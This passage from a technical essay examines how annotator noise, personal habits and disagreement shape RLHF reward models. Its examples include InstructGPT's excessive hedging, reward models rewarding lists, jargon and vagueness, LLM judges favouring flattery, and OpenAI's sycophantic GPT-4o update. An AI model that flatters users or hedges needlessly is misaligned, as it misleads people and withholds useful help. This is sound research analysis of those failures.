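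Some of the 44 cases may not be inconsistencies. After the first turn, PRISM users compared two responses from one model, which could easily reply to "Hello" or "Thank you" with the same sentence twice. A user might then give the identical replies different scores only because the interface required two scores. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but none of the filtering steps they list requires this.

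Their second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, gives clearer evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", but 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but in 7.9 per cent of cases an annotator rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

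Still, there were only seven pairs, and one researcher decided which were equivalent. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so annotators may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

All these figures also concern ratings, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator who scores everything 30 points lower in the afternoon still ranks the responses in the same order. The rates of inconsistent ratings therefore cannot be used to estimate how many comparisons are mislabelled.

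### A filter that can remove sincere views

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens to harm labels without the less consistent annotators. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random}}.$$

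A ratio near 1 means that her ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

Their main reported result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points, but both figures probably overstate the effect. The 13.2 points are the difference in mean rating between annotators below and above the median ratio. If the two groups are the same size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall mean by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

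The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators. An appendix reports that 17 prompts changed label when the panels came from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The total of 28 would be 18.6 per cent of about 150 prompts. If the headline figure comes from this sum, filtering for consistency flipped only about 11 per cent. The paper does not reconcile the numbers.

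A bigger problem is that the ratio does not measure whether someone would give the same answer twice. Suppose two annotators rate the harm of five prompts about self-injury. The first gives all five 100. The second gives 90 to two prompts that ask for methods and 20 to three that ask how to recognise risks. The second would give the same ratings next month, but her variance is 1,176 and the first annotator's is zero. Unless her other ratings vary at least as much, her ratio exceeds 1 and the filter is likely to remove her. Removing her would discard a sincere view that discussing risks is mostly harmless and raise the average harm rating.

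This could help explain why less consistent annotators seemed more permissive. Ratings also can't go above 100, so a theme everyone finds appalling will have a high average and little variance. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, the ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, which suggests it partly measures the subject matter.

Age, sex, race, politics and education explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't remove people from one demographic group in particular. But it could still remove people with an unusual view of harm, who may not share a demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

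Repeating items would be a fairer test. They recommend showing each annotator 5 to 8 per cent of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. The runner who always picks A would pass, because she would make the same choice both times. Twenty repeats are usually enough to tell a careful annotator from one who clicks at random, but they measure consistency only roughly. Someone who would repeat 80 per cent of her choices over the long run could score anywhere from about 60 to nearly 100 per cent.

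### What random flips do to a reward

Now suppose that the errors really are slips, and that each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. If annotators truly prefer A to B with probability $p$, the share of labels that favour A is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this gives $q = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward difference falls from $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The difference stays positive for any flip rate below one half, so A still gets the higher reward. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that was equally likely to produce either response, the policy produces A 2.8 times as often as B, compared with nine times as often without label flips.

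Random flips shrink large score differences proportionally more than small ones, so a developer can't correct for them by choosing a smaller $\beta$, as they could if the loss of contrast were uniform. Suppose B also beats a third response, C, with probability 0.9. The true difference between A and C is then 4.39, and A should win almost 99 per cent of the time. After the flips, A wins 79 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.34. But the differences between A and B and between B and C add up to $1.05 + 1.05 = 2.10$. No set of scores fits all three pairs, even with unlimited labels, so the flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model.

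This calculation assumes many labels per pair. With only one, the reward model is trained on a win or a loss for that pair instead of the figure of 0.74, and 26 per cent of the time the label favours the less popular response. The majority of three labels still favours that response 17 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 11 per cent. A model that treats similar pairs alike can average out these errors, but a flexible model that can distinguish individual pairs can lower its loss by memorising each label, whether or not it matches the majority preference.

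How much a reward model memorises its labels depends on the model and its training. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested a 435-million-parameter reward model on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, about 160,000 comparisons that had been part of its training data. The model still contradicted 26 per cent of the labels, so it had clearly not memorised them all. A larger model, or one trained for longer, could behave differently.

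### What agreement between annotators says about accuracy

Flip rates are hard to observe, so developers usually report how often annotators agree. In InstructGPT, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, and those in a separate group agreed with one another on 77.3 per cent. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63 per cent of the time. These figures date from 2022 and describe particular teams and tasks, not human agreement in general.

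A reward model can be more than 72.6 per cent accurate on the InstructGPT data, even though annotators agree with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time. Two annotators disagree when one of them picks the less popular response, whereas a reward model can pick the popular response every time. If each annotator picks the popular response with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 72.6 per cent then implies $p \approx 0.84$, so a model that always picked the popular response would match about 84 per cent of individual labels.

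That assumes all pairs are equally difficult. If annotators were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.6 per cent. The true ceiling lies between these two extremes. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by annotators in their training data, so their room to improve may have been as little as 0.2 points or more than ten.

The ceiling applies only when a model has to predict one new label without knowing who gave it. A model that memorises its training data can reach 100 per cent accuracy on that data. Accuracy against a majority vote can also exceed the ceiling. If all pairs are equally difficult and $p = 0.84$, a perfect predictor would match the majority of five annotators about 97 per cent of the time. High agreement does not show that labels are right, since annotators can all misread the same instruction.

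### Smoothing the labels and correcting the loss

Label smoothing is a simple defence against wrong labels. It uses the same loss as iterative data smoothing, but fixes every label at $1-\alpha$ instead of changing it during training. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the reward difference on a pair labelled once stops growing at $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39.

But smoothing does not undo the effect of flips. If 74 per cent of many labels favour A, smoothing moves that share towards one half, to 64 per cent, and shrinks the reward difference from 1.05 to 0.59.

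Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected the loss so that flips cancel out on average. Write $L_{w}$ for the ordinary loss on the label as recorded and $L_{l}$ for the loss on the same label reversed. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{w} - \varepsilon\,L_{l}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is $1.33\,L_w - 0.33\,L_l$. If 74 per cent of labels favour A, the total weight on A is $0.74 \times 1.33 - 0.26 \times 0.33 = 0.9$, which is the share of labels that favoured A before any were flipped. The same correction works for DPO and a separate reward model.

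| Training loss | Reward difference with many labels (true value 2.20) | Reward difference with one label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.05 | no limit |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Corrected, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 2.20 | no limit |

Label smoothing limits the influence of any single label but makes preferences look weaker than they are. The corrected loss removes that bias on average, but it increases the pressure to fit each label. In ordinary DPO, the push to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses approaches zero as the model becomes confident. With the corrected loss, it never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is one third at a flip rate of 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that training therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction on every pair whose label was flipped. They rely on the correct labels to outweigh this, and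 their theoretical analysis assumes that the parameters stay within fixed limits.

Their main guarantee is that flips multiply the error by about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. It also assumes a simple form of policy and good coverage of the possible responses. Matching the accuracy of clean labels takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

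To test the method, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used an automatic sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences, removed close pairs and flipped 40 per cent of the remaining labels. After 1,000 training steps, DPO with the corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88, smoothed DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Smoothing helped when they used PPO with a separate reward model, raising the average from 0.78 to 0.87, but the corrected loss raised it further, to 0.94.

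These conditions were ideal for the correction, because every pair had a right answer and the noise matched the theory's assumptions. The gains were smaller on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, where nobody knew the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values for it and got the best results with 0.1. With GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected loss raised the win rate of a Llama-2-7B policy by 51 per cent relative to the starting model's. Ordinary DPO raised it by 46 per cent and smoothed DPO by 39 per cent.

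The flip rate is difficult to estimate, even with more data of the same kind, because different combinations of true preference and flip rate can produce the same share of labels. A share of 74 per cent for A could come from a true preference of 0.9 with 20 per cent of labels flipped, from 0.8 with 10 per cent flipped, or from 0.74 with none. If 26 per cent of annotators really prefer B, a correction with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ reduces their estimated share to 10 per cent.

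### Finding the suspect labels

The corrected loss treats every label as equally likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues instead tried to identify the wrong labels. They trained ten reward models on the helpful-harmless data, each with the comparisons in a different random order, and averaged the ten score differences for every pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models gave the rejected response a higher score on average even though they had trained on the annotator's label.

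Pairs with an average difference near zero were often hard to separate. In one pair, with an average difference of 0.0027, the user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and the two responses were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set. GPT-4's label matched the human label on 96 per cent of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54 per cent of those near zero and 16 per cent of the 500 with the lowest. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest averages did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing the labels in these tenths improved the results.

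The reward model memorised the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. Its training loss there quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose. Smoothing helped, even though these labels were the least likely to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues then trained policies against reward models that had been trained with suspect labels reversed or softened. Policy training was more stable, and GPT-4 judged the policies clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests for help was smaller.

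Later work has looked for other signs of a doubtful label. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) uses the training loss on each pair and how much that loss varies. Reward models learned faster and generalised better from the half of the data with the lowest loss. But a high loss can also mean that a case is rare and important, like the runner's chest pain. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses data from the annotators to estimate how strong each preference is. It tested response times, annotators' stated strength of preference and agreement between annotators on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison. Response time worked poorly, possibly because it included the time annotators spent explaining their choices.

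### When the suspect label is a minority view

One objection to all these methods is that they treat disagreement as error. Suppose Wang and colleagues' method is applied to data in which 80 per cent of annotators consistently prefer a firm plan and 20 per cent consistently prefer caution. Ten reward models trained on these labels will all learn to favour firm plans, because changing the order of the data does not change the majority. Every cautious label will then look like a possible error. Reversing those labels makes the preference unanimous, and the best-fitting reward difference rises from 1.39 to infinity.

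A check by another language model may not catch this. Revel and colleagues examined pairs on which the reward model contradicted the human label both before and after training on the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34 per cent of these pairs, compared with 86 per cent of those where the reward model had matched the label both times. The human labels may be wrong, or the two models may apply a similar standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that some annotators don't share. Revel and colleagues describe the agreement between the models as a shared interpretation that sometimes differs from the human one.

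Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the "noise" had a pattern. Ordinary reward models did better than the denoised ones on the original validation labels, but were less stable on GPT-4's labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary models had overfitted to noise, but memorising randomly flipped labels cannot help a model predict new comparisons. If the advantage was real, the ordinary models had learned something annotators did consistently, which could be a shared mistake or a shared preference.

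The objection applies to some labels more than others. No one's values are lost when a developer discards a high score for a response that only repeats the prompt. But one label per comparison isn't enough evidence to distinguish such a mistake from a considered minority view.

More annotators per comparison would help to show how divided people are. A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, simulated different ways to spend an annotation budget. Having a few people rate many examples was best for measuring agreement with the majority, but having more than ten people rate each of fewer examples was better for capturing the range of opinion. The study was about benchmarks, but developers collecting training data face the same trade-off.

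Even a hundred annotators could not show why they disagree unless some of them judged the same comparison twice. Suppose 74 per cent of labels on the runner's pair favour A. If every annotator is undecided and picks A with probability 0.74 each time, each will repeat her choice only 62 per cent of the time. If 74 per cent always pick A and the others always pick B, everyone repeats their choice. Two different annotators agree 62 per cent of the time in both cases, so agreement between annotators cannot distinguish the two cases. A reward difference of 1.05 describes each annotator well in the first case but none of them in the second, where the developer has to decide how to represent two groups with opposite views.

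## Learning the habits of a few annotators

Annotator idiosyncrasy is a stable taste or habit that particular annotators have and the intended population does not share. The annotator who races on sore knees, for example, likes firm plans. She would pass a consistency check, but a reward model trained on her labels will learn this liking along with the preferences she shares with other people.

### Why more labels from the same people do not help

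Take one measurable taste, such as how often a person picks the firmer of two answers. A developer has $J$ annotators judge $m$ comparisons each and uses the average to estimate the rate in the wider population. If the annotators are a random draw from that population, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Jm}.$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance within one person's choices, which includes slips and changes of mind, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between people's personal rates. Collecting more labels from each annotator shrinks the $\sigma_w^2$ term towards zero but does not change the $\sigma_b^2$ term, which only more annotators can reduce.

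Survey statisticians express the same thing as an effective sample size. If $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$ is the correlation between two labels from the same person, then $n$ labels carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten annotators, 1,000 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.02, the denominator is 20.98, so the 10,000 labels are worth about 480. A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible. But if people pick the firmer answer half the time on average, it means that personal rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, with most annotators somewhere between 36 and 64 per cent. That is hardly an eccentric team.

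| Annotators | Comparisons each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 477 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 498 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3,356 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 8,475 |

Paying the same ten people to do ten times as much work adds the equivalent of 21 independent labels. However much they label, the total can never exceed the equivalent of 500 independent labels. This limit is $J/\rho$, where $J$ is the number of annotators and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels from the same annotator.

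The formula describes one average, but the correlation will differ between features. It is probably close to zero for whether a sum is correct and higher for tone. The assumption that annotators are drawn at random matters more. If one agency supplies all the annotators and they share a habit that users lack, hiring more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias from that habit.

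Early projects relied on very few people. Kirk and colleagues found that 20 people supplied 80 per cent of the feedback in Anthropic's helpful-harmless work of 2022, and that five supplied half of it for WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 system that answers questions using a web browser. When annotators label different amounts, the first term of the variance becomes $\sigma_b^2\sum_j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is annotator $j$'s share of the labels. A group of $1/\sum_j w_j^2$ annotators with equal workloads would give the same value. This group size is at most 20 for WebGPT and at most 31 for the Anthropic data, however many other people contributed.

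Those figures are old, and some newer public datasets spread the work across many more people. PRISM's users supplied an average of about 41 pairs each. At a correlation of 0.02, the whole dataset would be worth around 32,000 independent labels. This estimate is generous because several pairs often come from one conversation. Kirk and colleagues also found that only nine of 50 papers documented their workforce well, and recommended attaching a pseudonymous annotator ID to every piece of feedback. Without these IDs, nobody outside the project can calculate the correlation or hold out an annotator for testing.

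### Models that learn who wrote an example

Holding out annotators can make a large difference to test results. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which crowd workers had written the questions or sentences. They trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on examples from some workers and tested it on examples from others.

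The clearest result came from OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,500 science questions written by 84 people. Geva and colleagues held out five of the less prolific writers at a time and compared the model's accuracy on their questions with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. Accuracy was lower on the held-out writers' questions in all five trials, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets it was lower in about half the trials, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and up to 5 on MNLI. The individual figures are rough. For example, the 23-point drop comes from a test set of about 44 questions, and repeated runs of that trial varied by about 8 points.

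A drop could also mean that the held-out people wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10 to 30 per cent of each writer's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were just harder, training on a few of them should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI, which has 400,000 examples from 380 people, accuracy barely changed, so the writers there differed mostly in how hard their examples were.

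Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the writer of each example from its text, and it often succeeded. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 for those in MNLI. It was 0.8 for the person who had written 24 per cent of OpenBookQA. Adding the writer's ID to the input raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent and on MNLI from 82.9 to 84.5. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by 1.7 points, which could have been chance.

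These workers wrote text, whereas an annotator who compares two responses records only a choice, so a reward model has no direct information about who made it. But in PRISM and Community Alignment, people judged responses to their own prompts, and the style of a prompt might indicate whose taste to apply. A reward model that learned this would better predict the same people's new comparisons, but not anyone else's. Geva and colleagues did not study preference data, but their results make this plausible, and their advice to keep people in the test set out of the training set still applies.

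### Habits that come from the instructions

Even a test on new annotators will miss a habit that all the annotators picked up from the same instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for which they had the crowd workers' original instructions. For each dataset, they looked for the most common word pattern among the worked examples in the instructions, then searched for it in what the workers had written.

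On average, 73 per cent of the worked examples shared one pattern, and so did about 61 per cent of the collected data. Workers sometimes exaggerated the pattern. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36 per cent of the examples in the instructions asked for the name of a person or thing, and nearly 60 per cent of the collected questions did too. Because the task itself might favour certain phrasings, Parmar and colleagues also compared data collected with and without worked examples for two of the datasets. The dominant pattern was much less common without the examples.

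When Parmar and colleagues trained only on questions that followed the pattern, a small model's average score was 24.5 per cent lower on questions that did not follow it, and a larger model's was 8.3 per cent lower. The difference is partly because only the small model's average includes DROP, a dataset with a very large gap. On the six datasets where they tested both models, the small model's loss was about 16 per cent and the larger model's about 8 per cent. Both models were tiny compared with current ones.

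Instructions for comparing responses can have a similar effect. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the ball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from their own instructions, which told annotators to reward epistemic humility. If annotators tended to prefer answers that hedged, the reward model would have learned to score hedging highly, even on simple questions. New annotators following the same instructions would probably have made the same choices.

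### What InstructGPT's test on new annotators covered

In the five-way split of InstructGPT's annotators, reward-model accuracy fell from 72.4 per cent on familiar annotators to 69.6 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The fall is bigger than the reported margins of 0.4 and 0.9 points. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, so the reward models lost about an eighth of their advantage over chance. Even in a team that OpenAI had screened and trained, some of what the models learned was specific to particular people, but most of it carried over to others.

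Ouyang and colleagues also tested the finished policy by hiring a separate group of annotators who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. The researchers concluded from both results that the models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers".

That conclusion is fair for habits that vary within the team, but the separate group came from the same vendors, Upwork and Scale AI. Its members had not taken the screening test, which makes them a slightly more independent check, but the experiment would have missed any taste common to the people those vendors supply. The training annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. GPT-3 was also a weak baseline, since it often failed to follow the instruction at all. Someone can prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 without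 sharing the annotators' views on how cautious an answer should be. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and asked for work with broader groups of users.

### From a habit to a shortcut

An annotator may choose a longer answer because it contains a warning the shorter one lacks. A reward model can detect length much more easily than it can judge whether the warning is sound, and learning either one lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. If the model relies on length, it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts preference in the training data without being a reason for it. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models learned a similar shortcut based on the source of a response, by learning which chatbots' styles usually won.

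In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection of preference data behind many open reward models. Annotators had chosen the response with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none.

These leanings are mild, but policy training can amplify them. If format were the only feature affecting the reward, a list would score $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or 0.64, higher than prose. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that used lists half the time, the optimal policy would produce lists about 600 times as often as prose. By the same calculation, even the slight leaning towards jargon would make jargon nearly six times as likely as plain language. A real reward model combines many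 features, so its advantage for lists could be smaller or larger.

Counts like these cannot show whether annotators liked the list itself or the better content that happened to be in it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore built controlled pairs of answers for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any general effect of rewriting should appear in both. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes a claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

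They scored the pairs with four reward models trained on Skywork and took the majority view of three human judgements for each pair. For four of the five features, they recruited 300 people per study and limited each person to three judgements, so that no individual's taste could dominate.

The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the padded answer higher in 60.1 per cent. People liked the lists too, and disagreement between models and people was lowest for this feature. It was highest for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models' scores went against the human majority on more than half the pairs. The average rate of disagreement across all five features was 39.4 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, which chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. People chose it about 50 per cent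 of the time, and the reward models were close to that rate.

The 39.4 per cent probably overstates the fault, because a majority of three people is a noisy standard. Suppose 60 per cent of people would prefer the plain version of some pair. A model that always chose the plain version would be right, but the majority of three random people would disagree with it 35 per cent of the time. Pairs that differ mainly in style may often be this close. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version, which averaged 20.5 points, is less affected by this noise.

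The correlations also show that people, on average, slightly disliked what the reward models rewarded. Across the five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices. This difference in sign matters more than the ratio, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe by calling the features nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's.

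The source of this difference is less certain. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in the training data. That explanation fits jargon, which annotators had slightly favoured in Skywork and the new participants liked less. It fits vagueness less well, because annotators reacted to vagueness in the training data about as participants did in the controlled pairs, and those participants chose the vague answer much less often than the models did. The models may have learned to prefer vague answers in their original language training, or they may have rewarded the breadth that tends to come with such answers. The original annotators may also have had different tastes from the 300 people in each new study. They did not judge the controlled pairs, so the experiment cannot separate the annotators' habits from the reward model's exaggeration of those habits.

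### Training against a shortcut

Bharadwaj and colleagues address this with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds comparisons in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it, and kept the original winner. In the runner's pair, GPT-4o might rewrite the losing response B as a numbered list. A is still labelled the winner, so the reward model has to learn that a list does not make B better than A. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

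Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap in how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But nearly all the improvement in agreement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, and it rose for lists, from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, and for flattery, from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent.

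Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not overvalued lists or flattery to begin with. The design makes this likely because the added feature always appears in the losing response, which teaches a model that lists are bad when the aim was to teach it that they are irrelevant. Adding lists to some winning responses too would prevent this. The developer also has to decide beforehand which features should not raise a response's score, and the human participants would have disagreed with that decision for lists.

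A newer method changes how much each comparison counts and leaves the labels alone. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to strip formatting, padding and stock phrases from the chosen response, then check how far the reward model's score margin moves. If $m_i$ is the margin on pair $i$ and $m_{i,k}$ the margin after the $k$-th of $K$ edits, the pair's sensitivity and weight in training are

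$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big|m_i - m_{i,k}\big| + \mu\,\frac{\text{number of edits that reverse the ranking}}{K}, \qquad w_i = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s_i).$$

Suppose A beats B by 0.8, and the lead drops to 0.3 when the edit removes A's opening "Yes". The sensitivity is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as usual. If the edit instead put B ahead by 0.1, the margin would change by 0.9 and the weight would fall to its minimum of 0.1. Liu and colleagues repeat the calculation throughout training because a model's reliance on style changes as it learns. When they computed the weights only once, before training, the result was worse than with no weighting.

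They trained two reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on a public preference dataset called HelpSteer3. The main gains were on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more impressive style. Accuracy there rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for the larger one, with little change on easy pairs. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so style had been misleading the smaller model, and the method brought it up to chance. Even after these gains, neither model could reliably pick the better response when the worse one had the more impressive style.

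The weighting may discount comparisons in which the model's confidence is justified. For example, a margin that falls from 5 to 4.1 gets the minimum weight even though the ranking was never in doubt. The method also discounts pairs in which clear formatting was a sensible reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes remove useful content and that they tested only the chosen responses.

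Both remedies start from a list of suspected shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead has a language model propose surface patterns as small executable tests. It keeps the patterns that predict the label in two separate samples, then edits each one out to see whether a trained model depends on it. Of ten patterns in the MNLI dataset, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a related model, on six, so a correlation in the data does not establish that a particular model exploits it. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched preference data for patterns, but did the editing only for ordinary text classifiers.

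### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike these experiments, the sycophantic GPT-4o update involved a product in wide use, and OpenAI published two explanations of it. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave a more complicated account. The reward signal from users' votes was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, along with better use of memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

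Changes that are each harmless alone can add up to this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.2 towards flattery. With any one or two of them, the frank reply still scores higher. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, and policy training pushes the model towards it.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the problem here was not a shortage of people. Millions more votes would not have shown whether the advice was good for the people who liked it. Averaging dilutes one annotator's odd taste but does not correct a leaning that most voters share. OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave the votes or test the update without them, so its account supports only the claim that they were a contributing cause.

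OpenAI's checks before release had much the same gap. None of the required evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

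## One reward for people who disagree, and which users are served worse

Adding annotators dilutes individual quirks, but it doesn't help when people fall into groups that want different things. Suppose three quarters of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one 80 per cent of the time, and the other quarter prefer it only 10 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, the short answer wins this share of the comparisons:

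$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.625.$$

The best-fitting reward difference is $\ln(0.625/0.375)$, or 0.51, so the reward model ranks the short answer first. This ranking matches 80 per cent of the first group's choices and 10 per cent of the second's.

A model that knew each annotator's group could predict "short" for the first and "long" for the second, and would be right 82.5 per cent of the time. The reward model is right only 62.5 per cent of the time, and two annotators agree 53 per cent of the time. A developer could easily attribute both figures to careless annotators, because they would be the same if every annotator had preferred the short answer 62.5 per cent of the time.

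The reward model has learned the pooled rate exactly, without memorising anything, and more comparisons from the same mix of people would only confirm that rate. Policy training then makes matters worse for the second group. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that was equally likely to write either answer, the policy writes the short one about 165 times as often, so people who would choose the long answer nine times in ten almost never get it.

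The result also depends on who does the labelling. If the second group had supplied more than 43 per cent of the comparisons, the long answer would have ranked first. If the two groups are equally common among users, the original reward model is right only 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

With two possible answers, pooling amounts to a majority vote. With more, the result is less obvious. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who she is or which instructions she followed. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count:

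$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The Borda count is a response's average chance of being preferred to an alternative. It is equivalent to an old voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

A third response to the runner's question, C, refuses to give any advice. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank the firm plan A first, the cautious answer B second and C last, while the other 40 per cent rank B first, C second and A last.

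| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (firm plan) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (cautious answer) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (refusal) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

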